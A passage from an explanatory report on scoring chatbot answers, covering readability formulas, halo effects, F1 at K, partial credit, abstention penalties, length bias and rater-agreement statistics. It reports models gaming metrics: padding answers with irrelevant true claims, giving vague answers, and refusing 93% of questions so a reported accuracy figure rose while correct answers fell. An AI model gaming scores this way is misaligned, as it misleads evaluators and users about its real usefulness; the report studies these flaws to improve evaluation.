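The hospital study provides evidence that the distinction matters. Soni and Demner-Fushman used BLEU to rank the 28 systems by how closely their wording matched the question and the essential sentences of the record, then compared this ranking with rankings based on the students' labels. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones) was between 0.31 and 0.44 for using the record, but about −0.39 for answering the question. Systems that stayed close to the record's wording tended to be worse at answering. According to the researchers, systems received low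 ratings mainly because they rephrased the record without addressing what the patient had asked.

### Two readability formulas

Many medical studies measure readability with a formula instead of asking raters. The Flesch Reading Ease score and the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level both use only the average number of words per sentence and the average number of syllables per word:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

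Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A higher Reading Ease score means easier text, as does a lower Grade Level, which is an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs to have reached. The US Navy was the first to use the grade formula, according to *AI Chatbots in Pediatric Orthopedics*, a study of chatbot answers to parents' questions about bowlegs and knock knees.

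Here is a two-sentence passage for the parent:

> Offer your baby smooth peanut butter at around six months. Never offer whole peanuts, because babies can choke on them.

A two-sentence answer with 20 words and 30 syllables averages 10 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. Its Flesch Reading Ease score is 206.835 − 10.15 − 126.9, or 69.8. Its Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level is 3.9 + 17.7 − 15.59, or 6.0.

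Even these two results don't quite match. *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT* describes text scoring 60 to 70 on the Reading Ease scale as easy for students aged 13 to 15, but American sixth graders are usually 11 or 12.

Word order has no effect on either score. If "smooth peanut butter" and "whole peanuts" are swapped (and "them" is changed to "it"), the passage tells the parent to give a six-month-old whole peanuts. It still has 20 words, 30 syllables and two sentences, so it still scores 69.8 and 6.0. Reversing the word order within each sentence wouldn't change the scores either.

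A text can also get a low readability grade despite undefined terms if those terms are short. "Taper the dose once the titer falls" scores at grade 2.3, although many adults don't know that a titer measures how much antibody is in the blood. Explaining the term would help them but could easily raise the grade.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) gives an example of readability formulas disagreeing with readers. A summary of a medical paper mentioned acute respiratory distress syndrome and explained that it is "a very serious lung disease". Readers gave the summary an average of 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above.

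Layout doesn't affect readability scores. *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia* removed tables, bullet points and formatting before running the formulas, so numbered steps and a solid block of text can get the same score.

A writer can also improve the score without making the text easier to understand. If the peanut passage drops "because" and starts a new sentence at "Babies", the grade falls from 6.0 to 4.3, but the reader has to work out how the choking risk relates to the warning. "Give it when the baby is ready" scores 2.3, the same as the sentence about the titer. Every word is easy, but the parent doesn't learn when the baby is ready or what to give.

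### Formulas compared with human ratings

A human rater can take all of this into account. On the four-point clarity scale that Kara and Işık used, an answer gets a 4 if it is clear, well organized and easy for patients to understand, and a 2 if it takes effort to understand because of jargon or confusing wording. A clarity score also depends on the intended reader. The *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a rubric for summaries of medical records, gives the top score for language that is completely familiar to the "target user". It scores wordiness on a separate scale, since a text can be plain and still too long.

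In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) compared readability formulas with human judgments of 897 explanations written by GPT-4. Three people had judged whether each explanation suited elementary school, high school or graduate readers. The strength of the rank correlation with these labels was 0.35 for Reading Ease and 0.37 for the grade formula. Word count correlated more strongly, at 0.46. On a smaller set of explanations that people had put together, both formulas reached 0.58 and word count only 0.15. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 wrote longer explanations for more advanced readers, which the researchers describe as a length bias.

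They also examined the reasons people gave for their judgments of 90 of the GPT-4 explanations. The most common reason was vocabulary. People often cited examples and analogies when they judged an explanation suitable for elementary school, and cited its school subject when they judged it suitable for a higher level. Neither formula measures these things.

Readability formulas did worse when Cachola and colleagues tested them on 60 summaries of scientific papers, some written by experts and some by the older model GPT-3. Reading Ease had a correlation of 0.29 with readers' ratings. The grade formula, the most popular measure in the research they surveyed, had a correlation of only 0.16. These figures are rough because the sample was small.

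In *Quality and Readability of ChatGPT and Gemini Responses to Patient Questions* (Bal Avcı, Dağtaş and colleagues, October 2026), one chatbot scored better on readability formulas and the other on human ratings. The researchers collected answers to 40 questions about the acne drug isotretinoin from the free versions of both chatbots in January 2025. Five dermatologists who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer rated its clarity from 1 to 5, along with its accuracy, completeness, usefulness and overall quality.

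| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Easier or clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, rated by dermatologists | 4.42 | 4.27 | ChatGPT |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 37.9 | 42.0 | Gemini |
| Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level | 12.6 | 11.2 | Gemini |
| SMOG, a grade formula based on long words | 11.3 | 10.0 | Gemini |

The difference in clarity is small and was not statistically significant after correction for testing several criteria. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between raters and questions, ChatGPT was more likely to get a higher clarity rating. But Gemini scored higher on clarity for general questions and side effects, and ChatGPT led only on cosmetic concerns. The evidence for Gemini's lower grade levels is stronger, since both differences remained significant after correction.

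No patients took part, so neither measure establishes which chatbot's answers patients would understand better. Dermatologists already know the vocabulary and may not notice when a term needs explaining. They also rated ChatGPT's answers as much more complete (4.39 against 3.77), which may have made those answers seem clearer.

The dermatologists didn't agree closely on clarity, either. Bal Avcı and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers. The ICC for clarity was 0.39 for ChatGPT's answers and 0.63 for Gemini's. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, a study of questions about emergency care, the ICC for clarity was −0.18. A value below zero means scores for the same answer were no more alike than scores for different answers.

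A readability formula gives the same result every time, but it measures the length of words and sentences. A better test for patient information would be to have patients read the answer and then say what they would do. A study that can't arrange this should at least report formula scores as measures of length, not as proof that patients will understand the answer.

### Where the criteria overlap

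Accuracy, relevance and readability are hard to score separately, for example when a sentence is vague. Under the TREC instructions, raters decide whether they can interpret each sentence on its own before checking it against documents. They can call a sentence uninterpretable if its meaning is vague or ambiguous, such as when it contains an unclear "it". They then move on to the next sentence without checking whether the documents support the vague claim.

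A rater who saw only the answer "Give it when the baby is ready" would probably fail it on this test. In the hospital study, a vague reply was rated as "partially" answering the question, so vagueness counted against relevance. Other graders treat vague answers as only partly correct, which counts vagueness against accuracy. If a study scores accuracy, relevance and readability without saying where vagueness belongs, one rater may deduct a point for it under all three criteria and another under only one.

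TREC's raters can also meet vagueness again under relevance. The instructions class a trivial statement, such as that many treatment options exist, as unnecessary.

Whether a term counts as jargon depends on the reader the rater has in mind. TREC told its raters to think of themselves as health professionals, since clinicians were supposed to review the answers and explain them to patients. Under that instruction, the sentence about the titer would pass. Kara and Işık's surgeons had to judge clarity for a general patient population, so they should have marked the sentence down.

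Advice to see a doctor can raise or lower an answer's score, depending on the rubric. Under TREC's rules, an assertion that only recommends seeing a health professional is unnecessary. Kara and Işık scored patient safety separately and gave the top mark only to answers with clear advice on when to seek care.

A rubric can prevent some of this double counting by listing what a rater should ignore. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells a model that judges fluency not to penalize false claims, and to penalize an off-topic or incomplete answer only if that makes the text itself hard to read. The model should still penalize stray symbols and broken formatting. Fluency is also narrower than clarity. The three-point fluency scale in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, covers grammar, spelling, punctuation,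 word choice and sentence structure, so an answer can score 3 and still confuse a patient.

### The halo effect

Even when a rubric defines each quality well, a rater's overall impression of an answer, or impression of one quality, can influence the scores for other qualities. This is called the halo effect. For example, a smoothly written answer may seem more accurate than it is. Psychologists have studied the effect in human ratings since at least 1920, when Edward Thorndike described it.

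In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found strong signs that people's judgments of relevance affect how they rate other qualities of a model's answer. They hired online workers to mark ten kinds of error, and mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. Pairing an answer with the wrong prompt doesn't add either kind of error, and the instructions had told the workers to judge facts regardless of the request.

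In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Judged against these checks, the workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. The result concerns confident tone rather than fluency, which the researchers left out of the experiment because the models made so few language errors.

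Raters may also be impressed by signs of effort. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

Many studies report that scores for different criteria rise and fall together. In *How Accurate Is AI?*, Ralla, Biernath and colleagues (2025) had five urologists rate 30 chatbot answers about kidney tumors. *DiaGuide-LLM* covers answers about diabetes from GPT-4o and health professionals. The table shows correlations from these two studies and from the study in which people rated answers to their own questions.

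| Study | Criteria | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cambazoglu and colleagues | Completeness and relevance | 0.67 |
| Cambazoglu and colleagues | Relevance and correctness | 0.59 |
| Cambazoglu and colleagues | Correctness and readability | 0.40 |
| Ralla and colleagues | Accuracy and low risk of harm | 0.72 |
| Ralla and colleagues | Completeness and clarity | 0.68 |
| *DiaGuide-LLM* | Knowledge and helpfulness | Above 0.80 |

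These correlations do not prove a halo effect, because the qualities can go together. An accurate answer about a tumor, for example, is less likely to harm the patient. In the study by Cambazoglu and colleagues, some of the answers were snippets from Google results, often made of partial sentences from different parts of a web page. Such snippets are hard to read and likely to leave things out, so even a perfect rater would give them low scores for both readability and completeness.

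Researchers can separate the two explanations by estimating what score each text should get, given its quality and the rater's strictness, and then checking whether the leftover differences are still correlated. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) did this with student essays scored by trained people and by language models. When both groups were analyzed together, the leftover correlations for the human raters were between 0.36 and 0.59, which suggests a substantial halo effect. When the analysis included only the human raters, the correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26. Sunkavalli concluded that such figures can't be compared across studies that use different scales or calculations. The same caution applies to any claim about the size of a halo effect.

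There is better evidence that scoring criteria separately helps, at least for models. Sunkavalli had six models score each quality of an essay in a separate request instead of all at once. The median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six models. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes the same problem in models that grade creative writing, which tend to give similar scores for every criterion even when a text is clearly weaker on some. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion at a time in its main tests.

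Human raters can work in the same way by scoring every answer for accuracy, then going back to the start for relevance. Raters in the study by Cambazoglu and colleagues seem to have done something like this, since the researchers suggested a short break after each quality, but the scores for different qualities were still correlated. Scoring this way also takes longer, because with 300 answers and three criteria, each rater does 900 readings instead of 300.

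## Short vague answers against long detailed ones

The more statements an answer contains, the more likely it is to include an error. Suppose each statement a chatbot makes has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with four statements will then be free of errors 81% of the time, and an answer with twenty only 36% of the time. If any error fails the answer, the chatbot can more than double its pass rate by making four statements instead of twenty.

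A rule that gives points only for coverage favors long, detailed answers instead. An extra statement may match one the rater is looking for and earn a point, and the answer loses no points if the statement is wrong or useless.

### Concise or vague, detailed or padded

A short answer can be concise or vague, and a long one can be detailed or padded. These four replies to the parent who asked about peanut are all true:

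| Kind | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | "From around six months, as smooth peanut butter, never whole." | 10 |
| Vague | "Sometime in the first year, in a safe form." | 9 |
| Detailed | "From around six months, as smooth peanut butter, never whole. If your baby has severe eczema or an egg allergy, see a doctor first." | 24 |
| Padded | "From around six months, as smooth peanut butter, never whole. Peanuts are legumes that grow underground, and people in many countries enjoy eating them." | 24 |

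A strict count of errors can't identify the useful answers, because none of the answers contains an error. The vague answer is hard to fault because it makes so few specific claims, but the parent can't act on it. Word count doesn't help either, because vague answers can also be long. A chatbot could fill a page with advice to choose a suitable time and a safe form.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found plenty of padding when they tested five ways of training a small Llama model to be more factual. One method rewards the model mainly for the share of its claims that evidence supports. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, a model trained this way replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The reply scored 0.93 for factuality on a scale that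 stops just short of 1.

### Precision, recall and F1 at K

Researchers can measure this trade-off by breaking an answer into claims, each stating a single fact, and checking every claim against evidence such as web pages. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Recall is harder to measure, because for most open questions nobody can list everything an ideal answer should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that Wei and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2024, which was to set a target, K, for the number of supported facts that a user cares about.

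If T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the evidence supports:

Precision = S ÷ T

Recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. An answer with no supported claims gets 0 under the definition in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

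Now compare two answers. Answer A makes 4 claims, all true. Answer B makes 20 claims, of which 16 are true.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| F1 at K = 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | A |
| F1 at K = 5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Tie |
| F1 at K = 20 | 0.33 | 0.80 | B |
| Accuracy from 0 to 2, any error fails the answer | 2 | 0 | A |
| Accuracy from 0 to 2, the majority of claims decides | 2 | 2 | Tie |

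At K = 4, both answers reach the target, so recall is 1 for both and B scores lower only because of its false claims. At K = 5, A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, while B has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so they tie exactly. B scores higher at every K above 5. At K = 20, A supplies only a fifth of the facts wanted, so its score is low despite its perfect precision.

Neither three-point accuracy rule puts B ahead, because neither gives credit for B's twelve extra true claims. B can win only if the rubric also scores completeness. F1 has a different weakness because it counts all false claims equally, even though one of B's four could be dangerous, such as a claim that whole peanuts are fine for babies.

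### Choosing K and counting claims

A K of about 4 seems right for the parent, who needs an age, a form and a warning or two. A K of 20 might be too low for someone writing a leaflet on infant allergy. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding one model whose answers contain many claims can change every other model's score.

Amatya and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same biographies with several values of K. The F1 of the original Llama model fell from 0.44 at K = 5 to 0.33 at K = 29. The ranking of the six systems stayed the same, probably because five of them wrote answers of similar length. The sixth, trained with a method called FAITH, answered in three words on average. In the main comparison, it ranked first on precision (0.37, against 0.35 for the original model) but last by far on F1 (0.04, against 0.37).

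How empty answers are scored also matters. When FAITH answered a set of general factual requests, most of its replies contained no checkable claim. Amatya and colleagues scored these replies as 0, which gave FAITH a precision of 0.10. Leaving them out would have raised it to 0.78.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and drops it. It reports precision next to the number of supported claims, so answer A would have a precision of 1.00 with 4 supported claims, and answer B would have 0.80 with 16. Both numbers stay visible, but the count has no upper limit, so a model can always raise it by writing more. *Beyond Precision* (2026) keeps recall but replaces K with a list of important facts taken from documents on the question. Filler, such as the fact that peanuts grow underground, can't raise recall because it would not be on the list. Like a checklist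 rubric, this method depends on who or what decides which facts are important.

Simple claim counts can overrate long answers. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the biographies from every system that answered at length. Some answers also made nearly the same claim several times and got credit for each version. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the general requests. The real effect is probably smaller, because the automatic filter removed many relevant claims. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

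The scoring program also treats a true claim as false if the search doesn't find evidence for it. In the same check, the program was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Evidence for an obscure detail is harder to find than evidence for a generality, so these mistakes probably lower the scores of detailed answers more than those of vague ones.

### Separate scores for truth and detail

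A study can report truth and detail separately instead of combining them in one number. If answer A is fully accurate but brief, and answer B makes four times as many true claims but also some false ones, readers can then choose according to their needs. Separate scores don't give a single winner, though, which people who need to rank models tend to want. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) instead merges helpfulness and truthfulness into one reliability score.

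A separate score for detail also has to be well designed. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) grades answers for people who plan for floods, wildfires and other natural hazards. It scores specificity separately from relevance by checking each claim for four details: hazard type (weighted 0.6), location (0.2), timeline (0.1) and intensity (0.1). A detail scores 1 if the source documents support it and 0 if they don't, and it is left out of the average if the answer never mentions it.

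Suppose one answer correctly names the hazard and gives no other details. Its specificity score is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or 1.0, the maximum. A second answer gives all four details, but the sources don't support its timeline, so it scores 0.9, lower than the vaguer answer. The researchers left missing details out of the calculation so that answers wouldn't lose points for details that rarely come up. That is reasonable, but it rewards leaving out anything uncertain. A safer rule would fix in advance which details each question needs and give 0 for a missing one.

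Shomee and colleagues' results still support scoring specificity and relevance separately. GPT-4o's answers were more specific than Gemini 2.5's, but Gemini's scored higher on one of the relevance measures (7.08 against 6.69). Gemini's answers also changed less when the researchers changed the hazard or location in the question, which they took as a likely sign of generic advice.

### Partial credit for less specific answers

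"August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) pointed out that most tests accept only the full date. They built a set of 12,452 questions with reference answers at several levels of detail. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the answers range from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England.

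Each response gets two scores, accuracy and informativeness. Accuracy is 1 if the response matches a reference answer at any level of specificity. Informativeness is 1 for a match at the most specific level and shrinks by a constant factor at each coarser one. If each step halves the score, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1 for informativeness, Essex 0.5 and England 0.25.

The researchers also tried to make models answer at the level of detail they could support. They sampled several responses to the same question and had a model report what the responses had in common. When they asked ChatGPT for the birth date of Mark Bils, it gave three different dates, all in 1958, the correct year. With the medium-sized version of PaLM 2, a Google model, this method cut wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" instead cut errors by about as much, but the model then declined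 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under the sampling method. The sampling method also gave more answers that were correct but coarse, about 20% compared with 5%.

The size of the partial credit determines whether a vague answer scores better on average than a specific guess. Suppose a model is 40% sure of an exact birth date and 95% sure of the year. If a correct year gets half credit, answering with only the year scores 0.475 points on average, compared with 0.40 for guessing the full date. If a correct year gets only 0.37 points, the average drops to 0.35, and guessing the date scores better. On a 0, 1, 2 scale, putting true but vague answers in the middle level gives them half credit, whether or not the rubric's writers thought of it that way.

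Vague answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues note that a model could answer "Russia" just because a person's name sounds Russian. But the most specific answer is not always the best one. *InFact* (2025) lists a particular hospital, Honolulu and the United States as correct answers to where Obama was born, and Honolulu is probably enough for most people who ask. Telling a parent to introduce peanut at 26 weeks and two days would be more specific than "around six months" but no more useful.

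This kind of scoring needs a set of reference answers for each question, ordered from vague to specific, which is manageable for dates and places but not for a page of medical advice. *Granuscore* (2026) describes a way to measure how specific a sentence is without reference answers. Graders would need to pair this measure with an accuracy score, since a false statement can be as specific as a true one.

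### Credit for saying "I don't know"

According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), four of the best-known tests of language models give no credit for declining to answer, even when that is the honest response, so a model never scores worse by guessing. A three-point accuracy scale has the same flaw if raters give 0 both to a wrong answer and to "I don't know, ask your pharmacist".

A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses x points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above x ÷ (1 + x). With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 3 it is 75%.

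AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no access to search or other tools and are told to answer only if confident. A grading model sorts the answers into four groups. For a question on the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

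The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Partially correct answers count as 0, the same as declining, so a model gains nothing from a vague answer but also loses nothing. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is really a guessing rate:

Guessing rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, but it is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are wrong. Out of 100 questions, a model with 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones has a guessing rate of 100%, while a model with 10 correct answers, 9 wrong ones and 81 refusals has a rate of 10%, although nearly half of the answers it gives are wrong.

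Guessing rates vary widely among recent models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so later figures are not directly comparable. At the start of November, the lowest rates on the new version, as listed on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

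Carbon also had the highest main score, 54, as Artificial Analysis had announced in late October in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, 68% against about 59% implied by Carbon's figures. Fable scored only 46 because it must also have answered about 22% incorrectly, compared with about 5% for Carbon. Fable would lead if the penalty for each wrong answer were less than roughly half a point.

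A scoring rule can give too much credit for declining to answer. When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. Leaving refusals out of the calculation is worse. Amatya and colleagues rechecked a model whose developers had reported a rise in accuracy on short factual questions. They found that accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the published measure counted only the questions the model answered. The model had gone from declining 10% of the 500 questions to declining 93%, and the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

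More moderate incentives seem to work better. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining during training substantially reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

AA-Omniscience tests short facts with questions that each have one exact answer. A low guessing rate there suggests that a model recognizes gaps in its knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of a two-page answer about a drug is true or whether the answer is padded. In a long answer, a model can also decline one part and answer the rest, for example by explaining how a drug works but referring the patient to a pharmacist for the dose. A rubric for such answers needs a rule for whether that counts as an omission.

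### Adjusting for length

If raters favor long answers, researchers can try to correct the scores. They estimate how much scores rise with length, then calculate what each model would have scored if all the answers had been equally long. Some versions of AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares pairs of answers, make this kind of adjustment.

Adjusting scores for length is fair only if length raises scores without improving the answers. *ResearchRubrics* measured the correlation between length and score for three systems that write long research reports. It was about 0.24 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's systems, which means length accounts for about 6% to 8% of the variation in their scores, and lower for Perplexity's. Perplexity's reports scored lowest and were much shorter, averaging about 1,800 words, compared with 7,500 for Google's and 6,300 for OpenAI's.

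Longer reports may score higher because they contain more of what the rubric asks for. Each criterion checks for something specific, such as a required comparison, so padding shouldn't help, and some criteria deduct points for wordiness or tangents. Alternatively, graders may be more inclined to mark a requirement as met when the report is long and impressive. The benchmark's developers lean toward the first explanation but concede that only an experiment using reports of different lengths with the same information could decide between them.

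The citation figures show the same trade-off as answers A and B. Google's system gave 111 citations with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity's gave 31 with 90% accuracy. The Google reports had at least three times as many accurate citations, but also about seven times as many inaccurate ones. A researcher who will check every source may well prefer the longer list, but the shorter one is better for someone who won't.

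Other evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, completeness was one of the two strongest predictors of which of two long answers people preferred, and conciseness also helped when the other qualities were equal. Specificity hardly mattered, but this result is weak because the program that measured it came from research on companies' earnings calls. Model graders favored longer answers more than people did. GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases where it disagreed with the human choice.

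A length adjustment could therefore remove real content along with the bias. The crudest version, dividing the number of true claims by the length of the answer, brings back the original problem. If all claims are equally long, answer A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.80, the same as their precision, and a single safe truism would score as high as A. Adjusting for length doesn't help with vagueness either, since the vague answer about peanut is one word shorter than the concise one.

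Controlling answer length before the test is simpler than correcting for it afterwards. Soni and Demner-Fushman asked all 28 of their systems for answers of about 75 words, so a system could gain little by writing more. Raters still need a list of the facts that an answer of that length should contain, because a system can fill 75 words with generalities.

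## How agreement between raters is measured

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two raters gave the same score. It is easy to calculate, but it can be high simply because almost every answer gets the same score. If two raters score 100 answers without reading them, and each gives 93 of them a 2 and the other seven a 1, they will agree on about 87.

Several other measures try to correct for this, and they can give very different results for the same scores. The two tables below show how two imaginary raters, A and B, might score 100 answers for accuracy from 0 to 2. In the skewed table, nearly every answer gets a 2:

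| Skewed | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A gives 2 | 0 | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 0 | 7 | 93 | 100 |

In the balanced table, each level gets about a third of the answers:

| Balanced | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| A gives 1 | 2 | 30 | 3 | 35 |
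| A gives 2 | 0 | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 32 | 35 | 33 | 100 |

The raters agree on 90 answers in both tables. But in the balanced table, B agrees with 30 of the 35 scores of 1 that A gives, while in the skewed table B agrees with only 2 of 7. A developer who asked both raters in the skewed table which answers need fixing would get two mostly different lists.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce:

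Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. The expected agreement depends on how often each rater uses each level. For every level, multiply A's share of answers by B's share, then add the results:

Skewed: (0 × 0) + (0.07 × 0.07) + (0.93 × 0.93) = 0.870

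Balanced: (0.32 × 0.32) + (0.35 × 0.35) + (0.33 × 0.33) = 0.334

Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.870) ÷ (1 − 0.870) = 0.23 for the skewed table and (0.900 − 0.334) ÷ (1 − 0.334) = 0.85 for the balanced one. In the skewed table, the raters' agreement exceeded chance by 3 percentage points out of a possible 13.

Kappa differs just as much between published studies with high percent agreement. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), people and a language model judged whether answers met 664 checklist items. They agreed on 89.3% of them, and kappa was 0.76. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people scored the quality of medical conversations as 0, 0.5 or 1. On one criterion, 97.05% of their scores were identical, but kappa was −0.01 because almost every conversation got a 1.

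*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example of why correcting for chance agreement is useful. Out of 100 checklist decisions, a person marks ten as met. A language model that marks everything as not met still agrees with the person 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A model that finds five of the ten, with no false alarms, agrees 95% of the time and has a kappa of 0.64. Percent agreement makes the two models look almost equally good, although the first found none of the ten.

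Correcting for chance agreement can lower the measured agreement considerably. Norman (2026) tested 21 language models as judges and found that kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than percent agreement on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers.

### Weighted kappa

Cohen's original kappa counts every disagreement equally, so a 0 against a 2 is no worse than a 1 against a 2. For ordinal scores, this throws away information. Weighted kappa compares the average size of the disagreements instead:

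Weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average disagreement ÷ expected average disagreement)

With linear weights, the size of a disagreement is the number of levels between the two scores. Quadratic weights square that number, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

All ten disagreements in the balanced table are by one step, so the observed average disagreement is 0.10 with either linear or quadratic weights. The average expected by chance is 0.88 with linear weights and 1.30 with quadratic ones, because many chance disagreements would be between scores of 0 and 2. Kappa is 0.89 with linear weights and 0.92 with quadratic ones, compared with 0.85 without weights. In the skewed table, kappa stays at 0.23 with either kind of weight, because neither rater used the bottom level and no disagreement could be more than one step, even by chance.

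Five-point scales leave more room for the weights to matter. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, asked five chatbots 55 questions about HIV drugs. Two pharmacists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, which made 1,375 pairs of scores. The pharmacists agreed exactly on 1,191 of them, or 86.62%. From these same scores, the researchers calculated three kappas:

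| Version | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.799 |
| Linear weights | 0.870 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.931 |

The increase suggests that most of the pharmacists' disagreements were by a single point. All three figures are correct, and Huang and colleagues labeled them clearly. But if a study reports only "kappa = 0.93" without stating the weighting, a reader may compare it with another study's unweighted 0.80 and conclude that the first study's raters agreed better.

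These kappas also combine all five criteria. When the researchers calculated kappa separately, it was 0.881 for accuracy and 0.644 for clarity. Rao and Callison-Burch use an example with two checklist items to show how misleading a combined figure can be. Raters agree well on an item that most answers meet (kappa 0.9) and badly on one that few answers meet (kappa 0.2). The two kappas average 0.55, but a single kappa for all the decisions would be about 0.85.

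### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares only two raters. For larger panels, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over every pair of raters, or Krippendorff's alpha:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is the average difference between two scores drawn at random from all the raters' scores combined. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some raters skipped some answers. Researchers also choose how to measure the distance between scores. The nominal version counts all disagreements equally, and the ordinal version counts wider ones more.

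Ordinal alpha is 0.24 for the skewed table and 0.92 for the balanced one. The skewed result is slightly higher than Cohen's kappa because alpha includes a small correction for the number of scores. For yes-or-no decisions, Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relationship with Fleiss' kappa:

Alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) ÷ (number of answers × number of raters)

When three raters make yes-or-no decisions about 100 answers and Fleiss' kappa is 0.6, Krippendorff's alpha differs from it by about 0.001. Reporting both therefore adds no further evidence of agreement.

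Alpha can also be high when exact agreement is low. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in several languages, three models scored the answers on a five-point scale. They gave the same score 59% of the time, but their scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, and ordinal alpha was 0.82. The answers differed enough in quality that one-point disagreements hardly affected the order of the answers.

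### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats scores as numbers with equal steps between them and divides their variation into parts. One part comes from real differences between answers, another from differences in how harshly raters score, and the rest from other sources, such as one rater's dislike of a particular answer.

ICC for one rater = answers ÷ (answers + severity + rest)

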